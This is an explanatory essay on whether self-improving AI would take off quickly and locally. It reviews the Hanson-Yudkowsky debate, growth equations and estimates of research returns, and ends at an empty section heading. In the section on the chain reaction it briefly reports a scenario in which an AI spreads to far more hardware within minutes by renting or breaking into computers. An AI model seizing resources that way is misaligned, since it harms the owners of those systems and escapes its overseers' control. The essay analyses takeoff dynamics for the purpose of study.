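# Would self-improving AI take off fast in one place, and can the outside view rule it out?

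## The dispute and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the work that makes AI more capable, so that each gain helps produce the next. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up and carries AI far beyond human ability. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human-level research ability to far beyond it. Writers disagree about how long a takeoff would last, whether one project or the whole world would hold the gains, and what sort of evidence could settle such questions in advance. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over all of this in late 2008, and later writers still use many of their terms.

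### Good's argument

The idea is older than their debate. A timeline by Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists a remark of Alan Turing's from 1951, that once machines could think they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". It also lists a 1959 text by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. The version that everyone quotes came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument then runs as follows:

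1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any human can.
3. So it could design a machine better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to that machine, and to its successor, and so on.

The third step seems to skip some reasoning. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that if humans designed the first such machine, then human designers are capable of producing it, and a better designer should be able to produce a better one. He adds that the argument assumes intelligence can be compared between systems, so that "better" means something at each step. It also assumes that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities, whether a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to prevent it.

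Good gave no dates or durations for his four steps, so Chalmers added cautious ones. In his version, each stage follows the last "soon after", meaning within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the later stages.

Good himself expected something much quicker. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then be mainly a matter of expense, and one with the potential of the baby Newton would cost only a little more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, which he defined as far faster progress than science had ever made, with medicine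 making giant strides every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, but by 1965, as Chalmers notes, he had moved the date to 2000.

Both dates have passed, but they were guesses about when the first such machine would exist, and the argument is about what would follow. A more serious gap is that step three doesn't specify how much better the new machine would be or how long it would take to design. Good recognized part of this problem when he acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it does not.

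### The debate of 2008

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about an imaginary company, UberTool Corp. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself and go on improving the tools until it can burst out and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance and, if nothing would, why anyone should find the same story reasonable when a small team with an AI takes the company's place.

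The exchange ran for about a month, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. According to LessWrong, a community site that grew out of the same circle, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, and Hanson wrote a further post in 2014. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book published by Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the posts from the original exchange and a transcript of the live debate. The debaters used "foom" to mean a takeoff that is both fast and local. In a local takeoff, most of the gains stay in one project, which comes to outmatch the rest of the world.

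Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself could pass some threshold inside a single project and then improve too quickly for anyone else to keep up. Hanson argued that useful innovation consists mostly of many small insights from a large community, so machine intelligence would speed up the whole economy rather than put one project ahead of the rest.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that few developments in history would compare with it. Hanson expected the first machine minds to be emulations, software copies of particular human brains, while Yudkowsky expected programmers to write an AI directly. Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1 percent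 and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent. Someone who puts the chance just under 1 percent can still think the scenario worth guarding against, and Hanson said at Jane Street that somebody ought to be working on it.

A second disagreement, about method, underlay the first. Taking an outside view means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out, without modelling the details of the present one. A couple planning a new kitchen, for instance, might ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took and ignore their own builder's schedule. Taking an inside view means modelling the details of the case itself. The same couple would add up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiling, and work out which jobs have to wait for others.

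Hanson leaned towards the outside view. He saw the long history of growth as a few eras, each with a steady growth rate, separated by rare jumps to a faster one, and he projected another similar jump. Yudkowsky answered that a mind that redesigns itself would change the causes behind that history, so the old regularities might not hold. The statistician Olle Haggstrom (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, describes the contrast as one between extending empirical trends and reasoning from mechanisms. That description is roughly fair, but Hanson objected to the suggestion that he was merely projecting from a list of past events. He said his concepts came from the research literature on economic growth, where thousands of people had tried them on other growing systems.

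### Self-improving, fast and local

The term "foom" combines three claims: that AI improves AI, that the takeoff is fast (usually meaning months or less), and that it is local. People often argue for the first claim and think they have shown all three.

Self-improvement can be slow. If each generation of an AI takes five years to design the next, and each is 10 percent more capable than the last, the AI needs about 36 years to double its ability. Hanson gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without overtaking anyone.

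A fast takeoff can also be shared. If machine intelligence let world output double every month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. If 5,000 firms of equal size traded with one another, copied one another's methods and grew at the same pace, each could still hold one five-thousandth of the total at the end of that year. This is close to what Hanson forecast. He expected the economy to double every week to every month in the next era of growth, and the transition to take a few years at most. That is extremely fast by everyday standards, so it is misleading to summarize the dispute by saying that Hanson believed in a slow takeoff.

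A local takeoff need not be fast either. If a project starts with a thousandth of the rest of the world's capacity and grows 40 percent a year while the rest grows 5 percent, it catches up after about 24 years, and everyone would have seen it coming for two decades.

The debaters knew that locality was a separate question from speed. The motion at Jane Street was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Its only reference to speed was the word "soon". Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years, a looser limit than the usual "months or less".

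Definitions can obscure these distinctions. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole, so anyone who accepts their term also accepts a claim about speed. Locality is not part of their definition, and it does not follow from Good's argument either. In his 1962 essay, Good imagined the first two such machines in America and Russia and hoped they would choose to link up. He thought there should eventually be only one, controlled by the United Nations.

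The speed of a takeoff determines how much time people have to react. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and AI capability doubles every year, capability will be four times greater when the law takes effect than when drafting began. If capability doubles every month, the factor is about 17 million. Locality determines how many actors hold the resulting power. When thousands of firms and dozens of governments share the gains, rivalry, trade and law still restrain each of them. When one project holds them, the outcome depends heavily on its AI's goals and on who, if anyone, controls it. Chalmers lists both the end of disease and poverty and the end of the human race as possible results of an intelligence explosion. A fast, local takeoff would leave the choice between such outcomes to very few people, with little chance to correct a mistake.

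### How growth speeds up or slows down

Most arguments about speed depend on a few patterns of growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it keeps doubling in the same amount of time, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. Exponential growth can be slow, as in an economy that grows 2 percent a year and so doubles every 35 years.

Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time itself shrinks. Chalmers quotes an illustration that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Computer speed doubles with every two years of research. Suppose that AIs take over the research and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months and the next in three. The waits add up to

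2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and on paper infinitely many doublings fit in before the fourth year ends. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, though he sees little reason to think that its limits lie anywhere near human ability. Yudkowsky later gave the argument up. Haggstrom, who used to introduce the subject with it, came to think this a mistake, because an intelligent newcomer can easily refute it and then believe that the whole idea has fallen.

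The illustration leaves out diminishing returns, the tendency of each further unit of effort to produce less progress than the one before. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the next doubling may need more work than the last. Doublings then get shorter only if research speed grows by more than the work required. The table shows the result for an AI that does all of its own research, at a speed proportional to its capability, and whose first doubling takes two years.

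| Work that each doubling needs, compared with the one before | Years until 2× | 4× | 8× | 16× | 32× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.875 |
| Twice as much | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Four times as much | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 62 |

The top row is Yudkowsky's illustration, the middle row is exponential growth, and in the bottom row progress slows to a low, steady rate even though the AI keeps improving itself. The rows differ in *w*, the factor by which the required work grows from one doubling to the next. Since the researchers work twice as fast after every doubling, each doubling takes *w*/2 times as long as the one before. Growth accelerates if *w* is below 2, stays exponential if *w* is 2, and slows if *w* is above 2.

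Returns can also shrink so sharply that growth only approaches a limit. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 10 percent better, the second adds 5 points, the third 2.5 and so on. Every machine then designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, but none is ever more than 20 percent better than the original. Hanson similarly objected that anyone can produce infinite growth on paper by modeling two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else. For a real foom, he wanted to see a loop much stronger than the effects that dampen it.

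Early observations may do little to distinguish the cases. If *w* is 1.9, growth accelerates and capability on paper becomes infinite in year 40, whereas if *w* is 2.1, growth keeps slowing indefinitely. But the first AI would reach 32 times its original capability after about 9 years and the second after about 11. A modest error in measuring capability could hide that difference.

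## The argument that self-improvement compounds

Whether an AI that does its own research speeds up or slows down depends on whether its ability grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Yudkowsky expected ability to win easily. In one of his 2008 posts he predicted a jump that would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He gave his reasons piecemeal, in the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky published as a book and in a later technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). Put together, they run roughly as follows:

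1. Progress on any problem depends on how hard the next improvements are to find, and on the ability and resources of whoever is looking for them.
2. The designers behind all progress so far, natural selection and then the human brain, have had nearly constant ability.
3. An AI that can redesign AI would improve the same ability that it uses for the redesign.
4. Feeding a process's output back into it like this changes the shape of its growth. The process will probably either stall or accelerate sharply, and is unlikely to go on growing at a pace that people are used to.
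5. Human evolution suggests that better minds do not become drastically harder to find as they approach the human level, so a stall is the less likely outcome.

### Difficulty and ability

Yudkowsky broke the causes of progress into three quantities. "Optimization slope" is the number and quality of the improvements within reach of the current design. "Optimization resources" are the computing power, observations and trials available for finding those improvements. "Optimization efficiency" is how well the searcher uses those resources. For a chemist looking for a better battery, the slope is the supply of undiscovered compounds that would work better than the current one. The resources are the laboratory and the number of tests it can run, and the efficiency is the chemist's skill in choosing what to test.

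Hanson objected to growth models that leave most things out, and he called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark". An AI's research might depend on the supply of chips, on electricity or on experiments that take a fixed time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, had allowed for one such limit. He wrote that if sensors and robotic hands hold research back, the equation should track how fast those improve instead of how fast computers do. The equation is then still usable, but growth may be much slower. If a project depends on a materials test that takes a month, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human still has to wait a month.

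### Tools that improve tools

When Yudkowsky says that human ability stayed constant, he means the brain itself. People have become better at research since the Stone Age, as farming, science and computers gave them more food, more knowledge and better equipment. But they could not use these gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better versions of the brain's basic algorithms, so later progress still relied on the same kind of mind.

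Hanson doubted that this difference mattered as much as Yudkowsky thought, and he meant the UberTool story to show why. In Hanson's terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use it to improve the other. These relations often form circles, as when lathes help to make better measuring instruments, which help to make better lathes. If the circle is short and each link is strong, the whole set of tools can improve quickly for a while. But such bursts usually run out, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

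UberTool's plan depends on starting such a burst in private. Small teams have sometimes gained disproportionate power, but Hanson could not recall one that had gained it suddenly this way.

Hanson chose Engelbart as his real example because hardly anyone had been in a better position to try. By 1962 Engelbart understood that computer tools would be unusually good at improving one another, and he knew in some detail what they would look like. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system that even included video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make his own team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped them much. He thought the team lacked the large community that supplies most of the small insights.

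Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed at an UberTool plan, but he thought this was because very little of each gain would have fed back into further improvement. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make a researcher 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2 percent, because the rest of the work is thinking, which easier editing doesn't speed up. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1 percent of the progress that it uses, making its own work 50 percent more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5 percent.

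Yudkowsky thought things would be different if the tool were a mind and could take over more and more of the thinking that the outside world now does. This explains Engelbart's failure reasonably well, but the AI would have to take over nearly all of that thinking before humans stopped limiting its progress. Suppose an AI does 90 percent of the research tasks instantly and humans do the rest at their usual speed. Its makers would be far better off than Engelbart, but research as a whole would go at most ten times faster, however good the AI became at its share.

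### An AI that changes the designer

Yudkowsky used two programming tasks to explain what he thought was new about self-improving AI. Suppose someone asks an advanced AI to write a chess program. The AI applies its knowledge and thinking algorithms to the job, and when it finishes, those algorithms are the same as before. Now suppose someone asks it for a better way of storing and retrieving memories. Because the AI has a memory system of its own, it can install the better version and use it on the next problem, whereas a person who invents a better filing system can't install it in their own brain.

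He thought people underrate the brain's algorithms because introspection does not reveal them. People notice the discovery of gravity or the invention of the scientific method, but not the circuitry that makes either possible. He suggested comparing humans with chimpanzees to see what happens when that circuitry varies.

Hanson replied to the general idea by asking why inventions such as farming should not count as recursive too, since they had also opened up new ways to grow. In a 2010 post he compared a mind to a city. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organized, and nobody fully understands that organization. Still, nobody fears that a genius will discover the deep theory of cities, build a super-city and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work well because people have got a great many details right, and the details depend on one another.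 Hanson thought minds were similar and would also improve best through gradual changes.

Yudkowsky answered a related worry by saying that a sufficiently sophisticated AI would know what each part of itself was for. He conceded that an AI without this knowledge would have a harder time rewriting itself, and that human programmers would probably still be driving its development.

A reader of his posts suggested that an AI might never have such knowledge. The program could be short and already well tuned, while the AI's abilities lay in an enormous number of learned connections that nobody, including the AI, could interpret. Today's neural networks fit that description well. Another reader answered that the AI doesn't need to modify itself, because designing a better successor would work just as well. That seems right, and the argument then depends less on Yudkowsky's picture of a program editing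 its own source code. It also makes each round of improvement slower, since someone has to train the successor before it can contribute.

In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that applied rules of thumb to problems and could also use them to change its own rules. It won a championship in the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then it ran out of useful changes to make, even with Lenat helping to weed out the bad ones. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight. Eurisko made its changes blindly or by simple rules, whereas a human designer can often see which parts of a search to skip. He therefore expected the main acceleration to begin only once an AI understood the theory of AI about as well as human researchers do.

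### Folding Moore's Law in on itself

Yudkowsky's clearest illustration of the argument uses Moore's Law, which he treated as a doubling of computer speed every 18 months, though it is strictly a trend in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced the trend with brains that ran at a constant speed. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he supposed that the engineers and the rest of the economy become software running on the chips they make.

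The waits then halve, as in his 1996 illustration, because each doubling still takes 18 months of the engineers' own time but only half as long on the calendar as the one before. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

The same idea can be written as an equation. Let *t* be calendar time, *y* the amount of time that the researchers experience, and *s* the speed of their chips. When researchers are human, experienced time and calendar time are the same, so the observed trend *s* = e^*t* could equally well be *s* = e^*y*. Yudkowsky chose the second reading, because thinking and experimenting improve chips and the mere passing of months does not. Researchers who run on the chips experience time at the rate *s*, which gives

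d*y*/d*t* = *s* = e^*y*.

Moving everything that contains *y* to one side gives e^(−*y*) d*y* = d*t*. Integrating both sides then gives e^(−*y*) = *C* − *t*, where *C* is a constant that depends on the starting speed. The solution is

*y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), and so *s* = 1/(*C* − *t*).

As *t* approaches *C*, the speed goes to infinity. With a starting speed of 1 and the usual 18-month doubling, this happens after about 26 months. The sum above gives 36 months because in it the researchers stay at their old speed until each doubling is complete, whereas in the equation they speed up continuously.

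Physics does not allow infinite speed, and Yudkowsky did not expect Moore's Law to continue forever. He imagined that chips might stagnate from 2020 to 2030, until someone made a hard-won breakthrough. The folded version has the same gap, but its researchers run on the chips. If they had moved onto the chips in 2008 at ordinary human speed, they would be thinking 256 times faster by 2020, and ten years of work would take them two weeks.

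Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the posts, objected that chip engineers already used computers, so the loop was nothing new. Yudkowsky proposed changing the computers to see how much the rate of progress changed. He guessed that Intel's engineers would need about 19 months per doubling with ten-year-old machines, and about 17 with machines from ten years in the future. But researchers who ran on the chips would work 64 times faster on chips six doublings ahead.

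Yudkowsky acknowledged that his figures for Intel were guesses. One commenter claimed nobody could design a modern chip on machines from 1998, because the simulations were too demanding. Yudkowsky thought clusters of old machines could handle most of that work, though he said simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem.

If Tyler was right, however, his point weakens the argument less than it may seem to. Suppose every doubling of chip speed made human engineers 20 percent more productive. If doublings still took a steady 18 months, each must have needed 20 percent more work than the one before. For researchers running on the chips, successive doublings would then take 18, 10.8 and about 6.5 months, and so on, for a total of 45 months instead of 36. The acceleration disappears only if the total amount of research done by humans doubled along with chip speed. That total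 could have grown through hiring as well as better tools, so settling this requires measuring the returns to research.

Yudkowsky called the example "not the tiniest bit realistic" and did not offer it as a forecast. It does not explain how a whole economy came to move into computers. It also leaves out the extra researchers that cheaper computing would make possible, and the likelihood that someone would try to make the software minds smarter. He considered the last omission the most important because he thought speed was a poor substitute for intelligence. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a human does in one.

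He had been less careful in an earlier essay, which the blogger Papworth quotes. In that essay he combined such a series with figures for computing speeds and the human brain, and got the year 2021. In 2008 he wanted readers to take away only the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them.

### The chain reaction

A loop can exist and still be too weak to keep going. Yudkowsky described a loop's strength with a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. For AI, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

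If *k* is ½, one improvement leads to half an improvement, then a quarter, and so on, and the total never exceeds twice the original gain. In general the total for *k* below 1 is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*),

which comes to 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit.

Yudkowsky's example of a low *k* was an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Suppose that *k* is only 0.2 and the compiler makes its own code 20 percent faster. The extra speed lets it find a few more shortcuts, which bring the total gain to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, but never past 25 percent.

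Yudkowsky's example of a *k* just above 1 was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. As he tells it, the team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, enough time for 14 doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase. At that point *k* was 1.0006. Someone who knew only the earlier readings would have wrongly expected the level to settle again.

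The length of each cycle also matters. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the "prompt" neutrons, which are released immediately, had brought *k* to 1.0006 on their own, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky similarly argued that an AI that has to wait for new chip factories would improve slowly even if *k* were high, while one that can rewrite its software or get more servers could use its gains almost at once. In 2008 he had pictured an AI spreading to thousands of times as much hardware within minutes, by renting computers or breaking into poorly defended ones.

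In the 2013 report he sketched what the world might look like for different values of *k*:

| Value of *k* | Yudkowsky's name | Why *k* might have this value | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | The easy discoveries run out, and each further step in performance needs many times more computing | Even millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one, and life goes on mostly as before |
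| Slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | The world economy already reinvests its gains and grows steadily, and any one AI is a tiny part of it | Growth speeds up gradually until output doubles every month to every year |
| Well above 1, with short cycles | Intelligence explosion | An AI can reinvest in its own size, speed and algorithms, as humans never could | The first AI to sustain the loop leaves everyone else behind |

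He attributed the middle view roughly to Hanson and noted that Hanson had not confirmed this. He also warned that these views were points on a spectrum, and that the spectrum reduces several separate questions to one number.

A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy argues that even fast exponential growth need not amount to an explosion. It cites Moore's Law, which at 60 percent a year gave a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement without fundamentally changing human existence. This is not a convincing precedent, because the chips were faster equipment for the same human minds, and the dispute is about what happens when the chips do the thinking.

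A more basic difficulty with the comparison is that *k* can change. Research uses up its easiest discoveries, so an AI might begin with *k* above 1 and fall below it later. Yudkowsky, who said he did not mean to argue by analogy, pointed to another difference that favors the AI. Unlike uranium when someone pushes a rod into the pile, an AI that meets an obstacle can look for a way around it. Both effects seem real, and nobody can yet say which is stronger. Fermi could calculate the critical point in advance because he understood neutrons. Yudkowsky acknowledged that no one understands intelligence well enough to do the same for AI, but he hoped that rougher questions might still have answers.

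### Stall or breakthrough

Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would be very unlikely to improve gradually. He expected its improvements either to die out or to build on one another so strongly that the AI improves very quickly. For it to improve at a pace people could follow, the returns on self-improvement would have to shrink at exactly the right rate.

This is too strong as a statement about mathematics. Suppose an AI's speed grows with the square root of the research it has accumulated. Its speed then rises by the same amount every year for as long as the pattern holds, so it neither stalls nor explodes. A commenter observed that the ordinary exponential equation, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, works for any growth rate *m*. An AI could double its ability every week, every year or every century, with no sharp line between slow and fast.

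Yudkowsky replied that the keyhole he had in mind was the range of human timescales. Conceivable growth rates vary enormously, and people would call only a small part of that range gradual. If an AI's doubling time could be anything from a second to a million years, a value between one and twenty years would be a coincidence. This version of the claim is better, but it assumes that the AI's pace doesn't depend on ours. At first it will, because humans will build the first such AI, improve it and make its parts. A reader in the same comment thread raised this objection and thought the gradual period might last for years. The coincidence argument is stronger later, when the AI does nearly all of the work itself.

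Phil Goetz, another commenter, suspected that Yudkowsky had left out negative feedback, meaning anything that slows growth more strongly as growth speeds up. Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns. He accepted that human economies contain negative feedback, since companies and governments add paperwork when times are good. But he blamed this on human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and asked why an AI would not remove it. An AI inside a company or a country would still face other people's rules, though, and removing those is much harder than improving its own code.

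### The evidence from human evolution

If the difficulty of designing better minds rises very quickly, an AI will stall however well the loop works. Yudkowsky looked for evidence on this in human evolution. The power of natural selection to produce new designs stayed roughly constant, so the time each step took is a rough guide to its difficulty. Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained ancestor. If every step towards intelligence were many times harder than the last, progress should have slowed drastically. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified", but thought a more careful analysis led to about the same conclusion.

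Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how fast evolution made progress. Suppose that evolution, working at a constant rate, raised intelligence by one unit every million years. Going from 1 unit to 2 would take one million years, going from 2 to 4 would take two million, and going from 4 to 8 would take four million. Each doubling would need twice as much work as the one before, so a self-improving AI would grow exponentially, but its doublings would not come any faster. For an explosion, the evolutionary record has to show accelerating progress. Yudkowsky described it as "roughly, linear or accelerating", and without an agreed scale for measuring the intelligence of an *Australopithecus*, it is hard to tell which.

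Brain size grew several-fold over about five million years, but this growth does not measure how much intelligence each addition to the brain produced. Yudkowsky advised against reading it that way in *New report*, the post that announced his 2013 paper. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so its growth indicates that extra brain was becoming more worthwhile for survival and reproduction. He thought the likely cause was better wiring, which made each addition more useful.

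Another objection is that the record comes from a biased sample. Only a species that became intelligent can ask how it happened, so its history may include an unusually lucky run of conditions that favored intelligence. Michael Vassar answered in the comments that such luck should have sped up all of the evolution leading to humans, not just the final stretch. His reply partly defends the comparison between early and late steps, but the sample still contains only one species.

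The largest gap in the argument is between evolution and engineering. Natural selection tries small changes to existing genes and keeps what works. A designer who understands the problem can skip most of those trials, but might also exhaust the easy gains sooner. Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that the evolutionary record might be completely inapplicable to AIs that programmers build, and he said it only "lightly suggests" a sudden jump in ability. But he asked why diminishing returns would set in at or just below the human level. Evolution has stopped there for now, but human brains are limited by the size of the birth canal and the food people can get, and neither limit applies to a computer.

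## Whether returns to research are high enough

Yudkowsky used evolution to roughly gauge how quickly better minds become harder to find. Economists have tried to measure the returns to research, meaning how much capability a given increase in research effort produces. They use records of human research to compare how much effort people put into a problem with how fast they made progress.

### The growth equation

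Economists usually begin with software and assume that the number of chips stays the same. Let *A* be software efficiency. If a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing it used to need, *A* has doubled. Let *R* be research effort, the amount of research going on at a given time. The growth rate of *A*, its percentage increase per year, is then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

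The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 41 percent, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as the software improves. If β is 0, research never gets harder. If β is 1, every doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

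The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI. If a fixed number of humans do the research and β is above 0, growth slows as *A* rises, so keeping it steady takes more and more researchers.

Now suppose that AIs do all the research. A company that makes its software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives a growth rate proportional to

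*A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ − β).

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. For growth to stay steady, *R*^λ must rise as fast as *A*^β, which happens when each doubling of research effort goes with *r* doublings of software efficiency. Anyone with good records of both can estimate *r* by comparing how fast the two grew.

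The table shows what happens if λ is 1 and the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months.

| β | *r* | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time to 32× | Time to 1,024× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months | 40 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 11 years | 75 years |

When β is 0.5, each doubling makes growth 1.41 times faster, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. Infinitely many doublings would take about 41 months in total. When β is 1.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, so growth keeps slowing.

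The starting pace doesn't affect which row an AI belongs in. If the first doubling took three months instead of twelve, every time in the table would shrink to a quarter, but growth would still fade when β is 1.5. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that *r* is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different model. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, which gives a number similar to Yudkowsky's *k*. In the paper's basic model, more money and more chips speed up progress without changing that number.

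### What would end the acceleration

In the model, software efficiency becomes infinite after 41 months when β is 0.5. Real software can't do this, because any task takes some minimum amount of computing. The AI would reach a ceiling of a thousand times the starting efficiency after about 40 months, and a ceiling of 32 times after 34 months. The ceiling therefore has less effect on how long the acceleration lasts than on how capable the AI is when it stops.

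Nobody knows how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, based their estimate of the limit partly on interviews about how far software might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. They called the estimate especially speculative. In an online discussion, one of them accepted that the true uncertainty was much larger than their simulation allowed for, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

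The time it takes to train models may limit growth before efficiency gains run out. When β is 0.5, the ninth doubling takes about three weeks and the eleventh about 11 days, but training a leading model from scratch takes months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time needed for each cycle of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential when cycles stay the same length. Suppose each cycle takes six months, and AI's capability doubles in the first cycle, multiplies by four in the second and multiplies by eight in the third. After 18 months, AI is 64 times as capable and still accelerating, but its capability never becomes infinite.

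Writers define an intelligence explosion differently. Cunningham and colleagues use the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. A 64-fold gain in 18 months wouldn't count by their definition, though it would alarm most people worried about AI.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that training time need not stop the acceleration. More efficient algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient too, so the cycle could get shorter as the software improves. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a run that took three months can take nine days. The run gets shorter only if the company uses the gain to train the same kind of model faster. Companies have often preferred to use such gains to train a more capable model, and the run then takes as long as before.

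Like Yudkowsky's *k*, *r* can also fall along the way. In Burtsev's model, the loop weakens as an approach nears its limit, until someone finds a new approach with more room for improvement.

### Estimates from past research

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with progress in several fields. As Cunningham and colleagues summarize it, steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research. This shows that β is above 0, but not whether β is below λ, as an intelligence explosion requires. People sometimes take the finding as evidence against an explosion without making this distinction.

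For example, Bloom's team found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s, which is a little over four doublings of effort. Over the same four decades or so, the number of transistors doubled about twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of the transistor count, so *r* was about 5. With *r* that high, Yudkowsky's folded-in Moore's Law would accelerate strongly even though ideas got much harder to find. It would still need factories, and returns in chip design may not resemble returns in AI software.

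In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) present estimates of the returns to research for three kinds of AI software: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it. Ho and Whitfill conclude that a software explosion is hard to rule out, and note that the data are poor.

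Estimates of *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, depend on how effort is counted. Suppose a company doubles its staff and runs eight times as many experiments, and its software becomes four times as efficient. If effort means staff, one doubling of effort produced two doublings of efficiency, and *r* is 2. If effort means experiments, three doublings produced two, and *r* is 0.67. We would predict an explosion from the first value and a slowdown from the second.

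Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, see more support for an intelligence explosion in the evidence than most do. They think it suggests that AIs able to automate AI research could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. But they claim only that this could happen after full automation, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim, because *r* may well be below 1.

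### The compute bottleneck

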